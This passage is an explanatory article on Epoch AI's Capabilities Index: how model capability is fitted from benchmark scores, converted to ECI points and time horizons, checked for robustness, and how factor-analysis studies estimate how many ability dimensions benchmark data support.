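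Two of the 255 values remain undetermined, because the predicted scores depend only on the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by a slope. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. So the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5's capability of 2.65 is therefore 2.65 units above WinoGrande's difficulty, and the formula predicts a score of σ(2.65), or 93%, on that benchmark.

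The predictions typically missed the actual scores by about 10 percentage points, and the overall R² was 0.86. The fit was better for benchmarks with more data, with an average R² of 0.71 for those with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, where models guess the location of a photograph, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat these differences as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise their models for different skills.

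They also warn that difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks are very uncertain and, they think, somewhat too high. Most models score close to zero on a new and difficult benchmark, so nearly all the data falls on the flat part of the curve.

### Converting capability units to ECI points

The ECI puts the same kind of estimate on a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the paper these two models have capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so a difference of 0.84 units corresponds to 20 ECI points, or about 24 points per unit.

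The conversion is approximate, because the paper and the index use different data and Epoch AI has refitted the index many times. The table compares the converted values with the ECI values Epoch AI published from its 1 September 2026 data.

| Model | Capability in the paper | Converted to ECI points | ECI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
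| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 | 130 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 150 |

The converted values are within 2.5 points of the later ones. The frontier in the paper rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points a year (11 to 16).

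Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of this rise came from better algorithms and how much from more training compute. Within each of three families of Llama models, capability rose with the logarithm of compute, by an average of 0.39 units (9 ECI points) for every tenfold increase. Algorithmic improvements added about 0.3 units a year at a fixed level of compute, more than half of the total rise. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell about sixfold each year, though estimates for individual families ranged from almost no improvement to a factor of 50. The sixfold estimate is higher than most earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

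### Converting capability to time horizons

Ho and colleagues also translated capability into METR's time horizons. They took the models for which METR had published a horizon, fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them, and checked it on the rest. The result was

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C_m - 4.58),

with an R² of 0.85. The horizon is in minutes. For GPT-5 the formula gives about 3 hours, compared with METR's own estimate of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

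Two quantities that both rise over time will correlate whether or not they measure the same thing, so an R² of 0.85 is less impressive than it looks. Comparing it with the R² of single benchmarks is more useful, because scores on those also rise over time. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks had enough models in common with METR's data, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, reached 0.75. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench had a negative R², meaning their predictions were worse than guessing the average. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. The combined measure had about twice as many or slightly more, so only about ten models were held back for checking.

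The paper gives a horizon doubling time of about 5 months in the main text but 4 months in a footnote. The footnote is right, because at 0.55 units a year the horizon grows by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year, which gives a doubling time of 12 × ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.55), or 4.1 months. The confidence interval for the rate of progress gives a range of 3.4 to 5.0 months, so 5 months is at the slow end of that range. One doubling corresponds to 0.19 units, or about 4.5 ECI points, close to the 5 points that Epoch AI cited when it launched the index.

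Ho and colleagues extended the trend to about 4.4 units in October 2028 and translated this into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The 17 weeks appear to be calendar weeks of 168 hours, calculated at a slightly higher capability of 4.5 units. At 4.4 units, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 calendar weeks or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. METR measures hours of human work, so the forecast amounts to tasks that would take a person about a year or more of full-time work.

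### Robustness checks

A fitted scale could depend heavily on arbitrary choices, so Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis with different ones. They first reran it 100 times, removing benchmarks at random each time. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55, and 95% of the runs fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This suggests that the trend doesn't depend on a few particular benchmarks. But every run drew on the same pool, so this check can't detect a bias that most of the benchmarks share. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the pool probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

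They then replaced the logistic curve with a clipped line, which rises straight from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side. The two fitted about equally well (R² of 0.868 for the clipped line and 0.864 for the logistic curve), so we can't tell from the scores which shape is correct. The shapes differ most near 0% and 100%, where the clipped line gives no information about how far a model is above or below the benchmark.

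Replacing WinoGrande with other anchors also made little difference. This was almost guaranteed, because a new anchor moves the zero and changes the size of a unit but affects the models' relative positions only through the small penalty. Lowering the minimum number of scores per model gave similar results with more outliers.

The starting date had a larger effect. The main analysis uses data from 2023 onwards because earlier data is sparse. Including the earlier data reduced the estimated rate of progress to 0.42 units a year, or 10 ECI points, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46 that barely overlaps the bottom of the original one. The longer series also puts GPT-4 about 0.6 units above GPT-3 and GPT-5 about 1.0 units above GPT-4, although many people found the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest two reasons for this mismatch. People saw many releases between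 GPT-4 and GPT-5, which made the step to GPT-5 seem smaller, and the estimates for the oldest models are especially unreliable.

The last check concerned developers who train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues classed a benchmark as "optimised-for" if any of eight leading developers had reported a score on it. They compared nine such benchmarks with ten others, all created in 2024 or later to keep the two groups similar in difficulty. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the optimised-for group. Ho and colleagues equate this to a sixth of a year's progress, but at 0.55 units a year it is more than a fifth, or about two and a half months. The gap is about 3 ECI points.

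Random divisions of the same benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, with an average p-value of 0.22, so the difference was not statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a real effect of this size. The classification is also crude, since a developer can report a benchmark without training for it. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. In that case the index would understate the gap between open-weight and proprietary models.

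### Whole benchmarks or single questions

Item response theory normally uses pass/fail results on individual questions and gives each question its own difficulty, as Truong and colleagues did in their work on scaling laws. Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score instead, because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions. This let them include more benchmarks over a wider range of difficulty, and so cover a longer period.

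The disadvantage is that the results depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, but its single score per model counts the same in a least-squares fit as the score from a benchmark with a few dozen. A benchmark published as two halves of similar difficulty would count twice, even though the questions and answers were the same.

Suppose a model's score on a coding benchmark implies a capability of 3 and its score on an equally steep maths benchmark implies 2. The fit puts the model at about 2.5. If the coding benchmark were split into two, the estimate would be about 2.7. A field with many similar benchmarks therefore influences the index more than a field with a single large one. Ho and colleagues recommend collecting results for individual questions to solve this. The current ECI still uses benchmark scores, so the problem remains.

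### The current index

In autumn 2026, Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. A Bayesian method starts with a broad range of possible values for each unknown and narrows it using the data. This gives a probability distribution for each model's capability instead of a single best value. Epoch AI reports the mean of this distribution as the model's ECI, with a 90% credible interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

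*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: better-justified estimates of uncertainty and the ability to compare models directly. The fitting software produces thousands of joint draws, each containing a plausible score for every model. The share of draws in which one model scores above another estimates the probability that the first is more capable. This probability can't be calculated from the two models' separate intervals, because the errors in their scores are correlated when they are evaluated on the same tests.

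The new method also treats errors differently. Under least squares, a miss of 5 percentage points counts the same at an expected score of 50% as at 99%. The Bayesian version assumes that scores vary less near the ends of the range, with a standard deviation of

2 σ_b √(μ (1 - μ)).

Here μ is the expected score and σ_b, unrelated to the logistic function σ, is the standard deviation of the noise in benchmark b at an expected score of 50%. If σ_b is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 6 points at an expected score of 90% and 2 points at 99%. Each benchmark has its own σ_b, so a benchmark with erratic results has less influence on the index.

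This gives scores near 100% more weight than before. The beta distribution, which Epoch AI uses to describe the variation in scores, can't produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces a perfect score with 99.9% before fitting. How strongly a high score pulls the estimate upwards depends on its logit, which is 4.6 for 99%, 6.9 for 99.9% and 9.2 for 99.99%. The cut-off is a convention, and Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice affects the index. The choice matters more as the best models achieve perfect scores on more of the older benchmarks.

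Epoch AI also changed how it fixes the scale. During fitting, it constrains the difficulties to sum to 0 and the slopes to have a geometric mean of 1, so no single benchmark serves as the anchor. It then transforms each draw linearly so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 take their fixed values. These two models therefore have no uncertainty on the ECI scale, and any other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

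Epoch AI has tightened its minimum of four scores per model, and at least four must now lie between 10% and 90% after normalisation. If a model meets this condition, all its other scores count too. A very strong model therefore qualifies only if it has been tested on at least four benchmarks that are still hard for it.

The index used 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI adds new benchmarks as older ones saturate, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven recent additions to Epoch AI's benchmark collection also fed into the index. Benchmarks that produce Elo ratings are not eligible, because the formula requires scores between 0 and 1. The code is public, and Epoch AI owns the index outright, although Google DeepMind funded the paper behind it.

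### Refitting and the frontier values

Epoch AI estimates all the values together, so a new model or benchmark can change the value of an old model whose scores have not changed. In Epoch AI's early edition with 147 models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 had an ECI of 134.9 and xAI's Grok 4 had 145.9. In the September 2026 edition, they had 140.6 and 146.9. Kimi K2's rise of 5.7 points equals about five months of frontier progress at 13 points a year. Some of that rise may come from additional test results for the model, but anyone comparing values published in different years could mistake such a revision for progress.

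A trend should therefore use values from a single edition. The table shows some of the models that had the highest ECI at release, with all values from Epoch AI's September 2026 data. These values predate the Bayesian method, and the intervals come from refitting the index on randomly resampled scores.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
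| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
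| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The interval for o1, which lies between the two fixed models, is less than 3 points wide. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, which lie outside that range, are more than 9 and more than 6 points wide, respectively. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later took the lead with an ECI of 166, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

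### Domain versions

Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, it keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in that field alone, requiring at least two benchmarks. A model with a maths value of 160 and a general value of 155 does as well on maths benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160, but less well on the rest.

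The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI adds 34 of them for the cyber version. It then refits everything with the older least-squares method and re-estimates the capabilities. Some models, such as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a score on the cyber version but not on the general index.

These versions can't show whether AI is improving faster at maths than at software engineering. Suppose AI improved twice as fast at maths as at everything else. Scores on maths benchmarks would then rise quickly as general capability rose, and the general fit would give those benchmarks steep slopes. Re-estimating capability with these slopes would produce maths values that rise at the same pace as the general index, because the slopes would already account for the faster progress.

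A one-off jump by a single model in one field would still be visible, and so would a lasting difference between developers. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a maths value of 170, the highest so far, but only 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 on software engineering, three points ahead of Astra, but is two points behind it on the general index.

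## How many dimensions the benchmark data support

The ECI gives each model a single capability value, so it predicts that two models with the same ECI will get the same score on any given benchmark. Real scores often differ, and Ho and colleagues concede that a single number can't cleanly capture what an AI model can do. They used one to find out whether the simplest approach would give informative results. How much information a single number loses depends on how much of the variation among models lies in other dimensions. Published estimates range from one to five dimensions, and most attribute between half and 90% of the variance to the largest.

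### Shared and specific variance

These estimates come from PCA or from factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed for mental tests. Unlike PCA, factor analysis assumes a model of how the scores arise, which for a single factor is

z(i, m) = λ_i f(m) + ε(i, m).

Here z(i, m) is the standardised score of model m on benchmark i, and f(m) is the model's value on the factor, which also has a variance of 1. The factor loading λ_i measures how strongly the benchmark depends on the factor. The error term ε(i, m) is the part of the score specific to that benchmark, such as the effect of a skill that no other benchmark tests. Factor analysis assumes that these specific parts are uncorrelated with the factor and with one another.

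In a one-factor model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, and the square of a loading is the share of that benchmark's variance that comes from the factor. Suppose three benchmarks have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduce these exactly, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The factor then accounts for 81%, 64% and 49% of the benchmarks' variance, or 65% on average.

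PC1 captures 76% of the variance in the same three benchmarks, because it absorbs some of the variance specific to each benchmark. *One Capability or Many* (2026) recommends factor analysis over PCA for this reason when the question is what a set of benchmarks measures. If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, the factor's share is exactly r, while PC1's share is always higher. For eight benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5, the factor's share is 50% and PC1's is 56%.

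A single factor can fit almost any three correlations among three benchmarks, but four benchmarks can show that one factor is not enough. Suppose that two maths benchmarks correlate at 0.8, as do two vision benchmarks, and each maths benchmark correlates at 0.5 with each vision benchmark. If one factor produced all six correlations, each correlation would equal the product of the two benchmarks' loadings on that factor. Multiplying the two within-field correlations would then give the same result as multiplying two cross-field correlations that involve all four benchmarks, because both results would be the product of all four loadings. But 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.64 and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, so these scores need at least two factors.

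Several descriptions fit the data from the four benchmarks equally well. Maths ability and vision ability could be two factors that correlate at about 0.63, or a general factor could affect all four benchmarks while smaller group factors affect the maths pair and the vision pair. The size of the largest dimension depends on which description the analyst chooses.

| Description of the same four benchmarks | Variance captured by the largest dimension |
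|---|---|
| Principal components | 70% |
| Two factors, before rotation | 65% |
| One general factor and a group factor for each field | 50% |
| Two uncorrelated factors, after rotation | 40% |

To make factors easier to interpret, analysts rotate them, replacing them with mixtures that reproduce the correlations just as well. *One Capability or Many* warns against varimax, a common rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated, because it spreads the variance of a general factor over several axes, so no factor can look dominant even when a general one exists.

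### Rules for counting factors

The simplest rule is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component below 1 captures less variance than a single standardised benchmark contributes. The correlation matrix for the invented maths and vision benchmarks has eigenvalues of 2.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. Keeping only the first component gives one dimension, although one factor cannot produce these correlations.

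Keeping every component with an eigenvalue above 1 can count too many dimensions. In a small table, even unrelated benchmarks correlate a little by chance, which pushes the largest eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, corrects for this. The analyst generates many random tables of the same size and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of eigenvalues at the same rank in the random tables. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, shuffled the scores of 22 models on four benchmarks 10,000 times and found thresholds of 1.81 for the first eigenvalue and 1.30 for the second.

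When PC1 is very strong, parallel analysis can hardly ever detect a second component. The eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks, and Krakauer's first one was 3.73 out of 4. The other three added up to only 0.27, so none could have reached the threshold of 1.30. A second component was also impossible to detect in five of his other six tests. In the remaining test, which covered nine models and six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49 and the threshold was 1.92. His failure to find a second component in any of the seven tests is therefore weak evidence that only one dimension exists.

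Fit indices avoid this problem by measuring how well a model with a given number of factors reproduces the correlations. The SRMR is roughly the typical gap between predicted and actual correlations, and analysts usually accept values up to 0.08. The RMSEA measures misfit relative to the complexity of the model, with a conventional limit of 0.06 or 0.08. The CFI and TLI compare the model with one in which all benchmarks are unrelated, and should be at least 0.95. For the maths and vision benchmarks, the best-fitting single factor predicts a correlation of 0.6 for every pair. These predictions are off by 0.2 within a field and by 0.1 across fields, which gives an SRMR of 0.11. That is above the 0.08 limit, so analysts using the SRMR would correctly reject the single factor that both eigenvalue rules would accept.

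On real data, the rules often give different numbers of factors. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied several of them to eight safety benchmarks. The CFI and a parallel analysis of shared variance both supported three factors, while a parallel analysis based on PCA supported two. The RMSEA improved with every added factor but never fell below 0.06. The only finding the paper treats as robust is that there are at least two abilities.

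### Three factors or one general factor

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, argued that the abilities of language models are not monolithic. They analyzed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a collection of benchmarks that tests many models under the same conditions. The models included several versions of GPT-3, and most dated from 2020 to 2022. They used the Hull method, which weighs fit against the number of factors, and it indicated three factors.

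The factors captured 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, about 82% in total. Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word in ordinary text) and reasoning. Language modelling differed most clearly from the others. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, correlated at 0.44 with reasoning and -0.50 with language modelling. GPT-NeoX, an untuned model, scored highest on language modelling but below average on comprehension and reasoning.

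The three-factor model fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26, and 29 models is a very small sample for estimating the 351 correlations among 27 tasks. Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples and found nearly the same three groups of tasks. A general dimension could still dominate even if there are three factors. The tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so PC1 would capture at least 58% of their variance, and the factors had correlations of 0.22 to 0.51 with one another.

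Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, emphasised the general dimension instead. In an early version, they reported a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variance. In the version published in 2024, they used newer data and a more detailed model, and found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance and a smaller group factor.

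One study started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, such as slightly modified copies of the same model, leaving 591. It then chose 12 tests, nine of them subjects within MMLU, and grouped them under four abilities from the psychology of human intelligence: reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and mathematics. All 66 pairwise correlations between the tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73.

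The data did not fit the four abilities. Parallel analysis indicated a single factor, but a one-factor model had a TLI of only 0.81. With two factors, the TLI rose to 0.87, but HellaSwag had a loading of 1.07, a sign that the solution was unstable. Ilić and Gignac finally used a bifactor model, in which every test depends on a general factor and the knowledge and reading tests also depend on a group factor. They also allowed three pairs of similar tests to share extra variance.

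This model had a CFI of 0.98 and an SRMR of 0.025, but its RMSEA of 0.089 was above the researchers' limit of 0.08. They accepted the model because simulation research suggests that the RMSEA can be too strict in such cases. They also arrived at the final model after several attempts on the same data, so its good fit does not independently confirm it.

The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, with loadings from 0.64 to 0.96. The group factor had an average loading of 0.50 on its six tests, so it accounted for about an eighth of the total variance. Given the mean correlation among the same tests, the first principal component would have accounted for at least 75%, so the choice of method alone changes the share by about nine percentage points.

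For human test-takers, the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in scores. Ilić and Gignac attribute part of the difference between humans and language models to random measurement error, which weakens correlations between tests. Their tests had a median reliability of 0.97, where 1 means no random error, compared with an average of 0.88 for the subtests of a widely used human intelligence test. They also caution that their tests were narrower than a full human battery and included no spatial tasks, which may have inflated the general factor.

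Kearns had far more models, but parallel analysis of his BIG-Bench Hard scores still pointed to five factors. The version of his factor model that depends on model size did better on fit indices that penalise complexity, and it no longer had a dominant factor. That is because this version attributes the shared variation to size, which is observed, instead of to an inferred factor, not because the tasks had less in common.

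### Claudiness

The older studies used models and benchmarks that are now outdated. Epoch AI used newer data to calculate correlations between 15 benchmarks, where each pair had at least five models in common. It correlated the models' rankings instead of their scores, because saturation makes the relationship between scores nonlinear. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category (maths, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. If maths and coding abilities were largely separate, the gap between the last two figures should be larger.

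Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied PCA to the scores behind the ECI. The first component captured about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The second component was borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and the rest were consistent with noise.

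The second component had positive weights on tasks in which a model acts as an agent, such as the simulated office work of The Agent Company (0.42) and the computer-use tasks of OSWorld (0.35). It had negative weights on two vision benchmarks, VideoMME (-0.35) and VPCT (-0.28), and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (-0.26). Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest values were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

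The five Claude models are successive versions of one product line, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence. But the pattern agrees with the fit by Ho and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a surplus on SWE-bench Verified and several Claude models have a deficit on GeoBench. It is also consistent with Anthropic's focus on coding and agents. The two analyses use overlapping data from Epoch AI, so neither fully confirms the other.

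Other evidence also suggests that vision is a separate dimension. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks listed by Artificial Analysis. They used principal axis factoring, a form of factor analysis. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

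Haznitrama and colleagues then gave ten models a set of tests adapted from neuropsychology. One was Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. Scores on the version with images had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks, but 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, for the six models with both scores. Correlations from so few models are very uncertain, but the contrast shows how a dimension can go unnoticed if hardly any benchmark in the set measures it. The ten benchmarks in the factor analysis did not include MMMU-Pro, the image-based test added for the later comparison.

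### A falling share over time

If developers have begun to specialise, the largest dimension (PC1) should account for less of the variance among newer models. Krakauer looked for this decline in 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen had scores on all five of his core benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, GPQA Diamond and MATH, a set of competition problems). Among these, PC1 captured 90% of the variance, or 77% after he removed the trend over time from each benchmark. He then divided the models by release date, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

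| Period | Models | Variance captured by PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 – 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% as the end of a period in which every developer followed the same recipe of larger models and more data. He argues that later models differ more because developers adopted new architectures, long reasoning and tools.

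The samples are too small to support much of this. When Krakauer shuffled tables of eight models and four benchmarks, which removes any real relationship between the benchmarks, PC1 still captured 61% or more of the variance in one case out of twenty. With four models, chance produces even higher shares, so 64% could easily occur with unrelated benchmarks. He acknowledges that the last period has too few models for a test. The decline from 92% to 80% compares eight models with seven, and he reports no test of the difference.

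Saturation could also explain a decline in the share, even if the models were no more specialised than before. By late 2024 the best models were close to the ceiling on several of these benchmarks, and the small remaining differences between them were partly noise, which weakens correlations. Krakauer notes that a saturated benchmark is useless for factor analysis.

He also calculated how the five benchmarks correlate after removing PC1. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was -0.24. He concluded that, beneath the general factor, gains in one ability come with losses in another. But removing PC1 produces negative correlations by itself, because it takes out any common rise or fall, so what remains of each model's scores must cancel out across the benchmarks. With five equally weighted benchmarks whose remaining variances are equal, the average correlation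 must be -1/4, close to his figure. The individual correlations are more informative than the average. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59 and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at -0.80. These values suggest a real difference between difficult reasoning and routine problems, although nineteen models are few for measuring it.

### Why the shares differ

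The studies used very different data and methods, so their figures for the largest dimension are not directly comparable.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Dimensions found | Variance captured by the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 HELM tasks | Rotated factor analysis | 3 correlated factors | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests, mostly from MMLU | Bifactor model | 1 general, 1 group | 66% |
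| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks | PCA and parallel analysis | 5 | 73% or more |
| Epoch AI | Models with 8 or more scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | PCA with gaps filled | 1, perhaps 2 | About 50% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | 1 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | PCA | 1 | 90% |

Burnell and colleagues' 33% is lower than the rest largely because rotation divided the shared variance among three factors. PCA raises the figure by including specific variance, especially with as few benchmarks as Krakauer used. Ruan and colleagues' PC1 share of nearly 80% across eight benchmarks also includes some specific variance.

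The range of models can matter even more. Suppose a model's raw score on any benchmark is its general capability plus a part specific to that benchmark, which has a variance of 1. Among models whose general capability has a variance of 4, two benchmarks correlate at 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. Among the strongest models alone, general capability might have half the standard deviation, and so a variance of 1, which lowers the correlation to 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. The largest factor's share of the variance then falls from 80% to 50%, even though the strongest models are no more specialised than the others.

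When a table includes both very weak and very strong models, one number can explain a high share of the variance without separating the leading models of a given month well. Epoch AI makes a similar point about its correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) and correlate strongly with other measures. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and its rankings can differ more from those on other benchmarks.

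The choice of benchmarks also affects the share. Ilić and Gignac's three measures of specialised knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 to 0.99, so they are nearly the same test repeated, which strengthens the factors they depend on. Epoch AI's set is more varied, with agent tasks, video questions and research-level mathematics, which may partly explain its lower share. Truong and colleagues estimated ability separately on each benchmark. Their estimates correlated strongly between most of the benchmarks they used for small base models, but less strongly among the four they used to study extra computation during answering (two years of AIME, Global MMLU Lite and MMLU-Pro).

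The safety benchmarks are an extreme case. Their average correlation was only about 0.10 across all eight, compared with 0.57 among five tests for harmful behaviour. Some of the tests for refusing requests formed a consistent group only after the researchers reversed the scores on one of them, which brought the group's average correlation to 0.78. An index that averaged these eight benchmarks would combine qualities that do not rise together.

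Krakauer and Epoch AI also handled missing scores differently. Krakauer kept only the 19 of his 39 models that had complete scores. Epoch AI converted scores to logits, then filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. If models are similar because they are generally strong, the filled scores will reflect that general strength, which may inflate PC1. But filling gaps can also add errors that weaken correlations, so the net effect on Epoch AI's 50% figure is hard to judge.

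### What a dominant factor means

An average of many benchmarks can reflect a general factor much more closely than any single benchmark does. Suppose a factor accounts for half of the variance in each of 40 benchmarks, and the other half is specific to each benchmark. The shared parts of the scores add up, while the specific parts mostly cancel out. The factor's share of the variance in the average is (40² × 0.5) / (40² × 0.5 + 40 × 0.5), or 98%. Ilić and Gignac estimated that this share, called omega hierarchical, is 94% for the total score on their 12 tests, although the general factor accounts for only 66% of the variance in the separate tests.

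An index can therefore measure the common factor precisely and still predict single benchmarks badly. When the factor accounts for half of a benchmark's variance, knowing a model's value on it reduces the typical prediction error to 71% of what it would otherwise be. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about the average in Ilić and Gignac's data, the typical error falls from 20 points to 14. If the factor accounted for 75% of the variance, the error would fall to 10 points.

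The specific parts cancel out only if they are unrelated. In the invented example with maths and vision benchmarks, the general factor accounts for 71% of the variance of an average score and the two group factors for 21%. Adding more benchmarks of the same two kinds raises the general factor's share to at most 77%, because maths skill affects every maths benchmark and does not cancel out. Claudiness affects the index in the same way. An index with many agent benchmarks would favour Claude models over OpenAI's, and one with more vision tests would favour OpenAI's.

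### Item response models with several abilities

Some test-takers differ so much in their strengths that no single number can rank them. Most people find the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI easy but do little better than guessing on the difficult science questions in GPQA, while many language models show the opposite pattern. The ECI formula cannot fit both patterns because its slopes are positive, so the test-taker with the higher capability must have the higher expected score on both benchmarks.

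A multidimensional item response model gives each test-taker several abilities. With two, the expected score on a benchmark is

score(m, b) = σ(a_b1 θ_m1 + a_b2 θ_m2 - d_b).

The abilities of test-taker m are θ_m1 and θ_m2, and the loadings a_b1 and a_b2 set how much each ability counts on benchmark b. The constant d_b makes the benchmark harder or easier. Suppose a puzzle benchmark depends only on ability 1 and a science benchmark only on ability 2, each with a loading of 1 on that ability and d_b = 0. A person with abilities of 2 and -2 would be expected to score 88% on the puzzles and 12% on the science questions, and a language model with abilities of -2 and 2 would be expected to score the reverse.

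The formula adds the abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. As in factor analysis, different sets of abilities can predict the same scores, because an analyst can rotate the axes and adjust the loadings to match. The scores alone may therefore support a particular number of dimensions without determining what those dimensions are.

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) used such models to predict answers in the WILD dataset. One factor explained almost 70% of the variance, and parallel analysis found that up to three components explained more variance than expected from random data. The researchers therefore gave each language model three abilities. Using two abilities, or more than three, sometimes gave better predictions, so parallel analysis doesn't necessarily find the best number of dimensions for prediction.

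A 2026 Bayesian extension of the ECI models four abilities and includes nine groups of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. It predicts held-out scores considerably better than a version with a single ability. The four abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering benchmarks. The leading AI models score above every human group on scientific knowledge, probably more because of broad recall than an ability to do research, but experts are still ahead on the puzzles.

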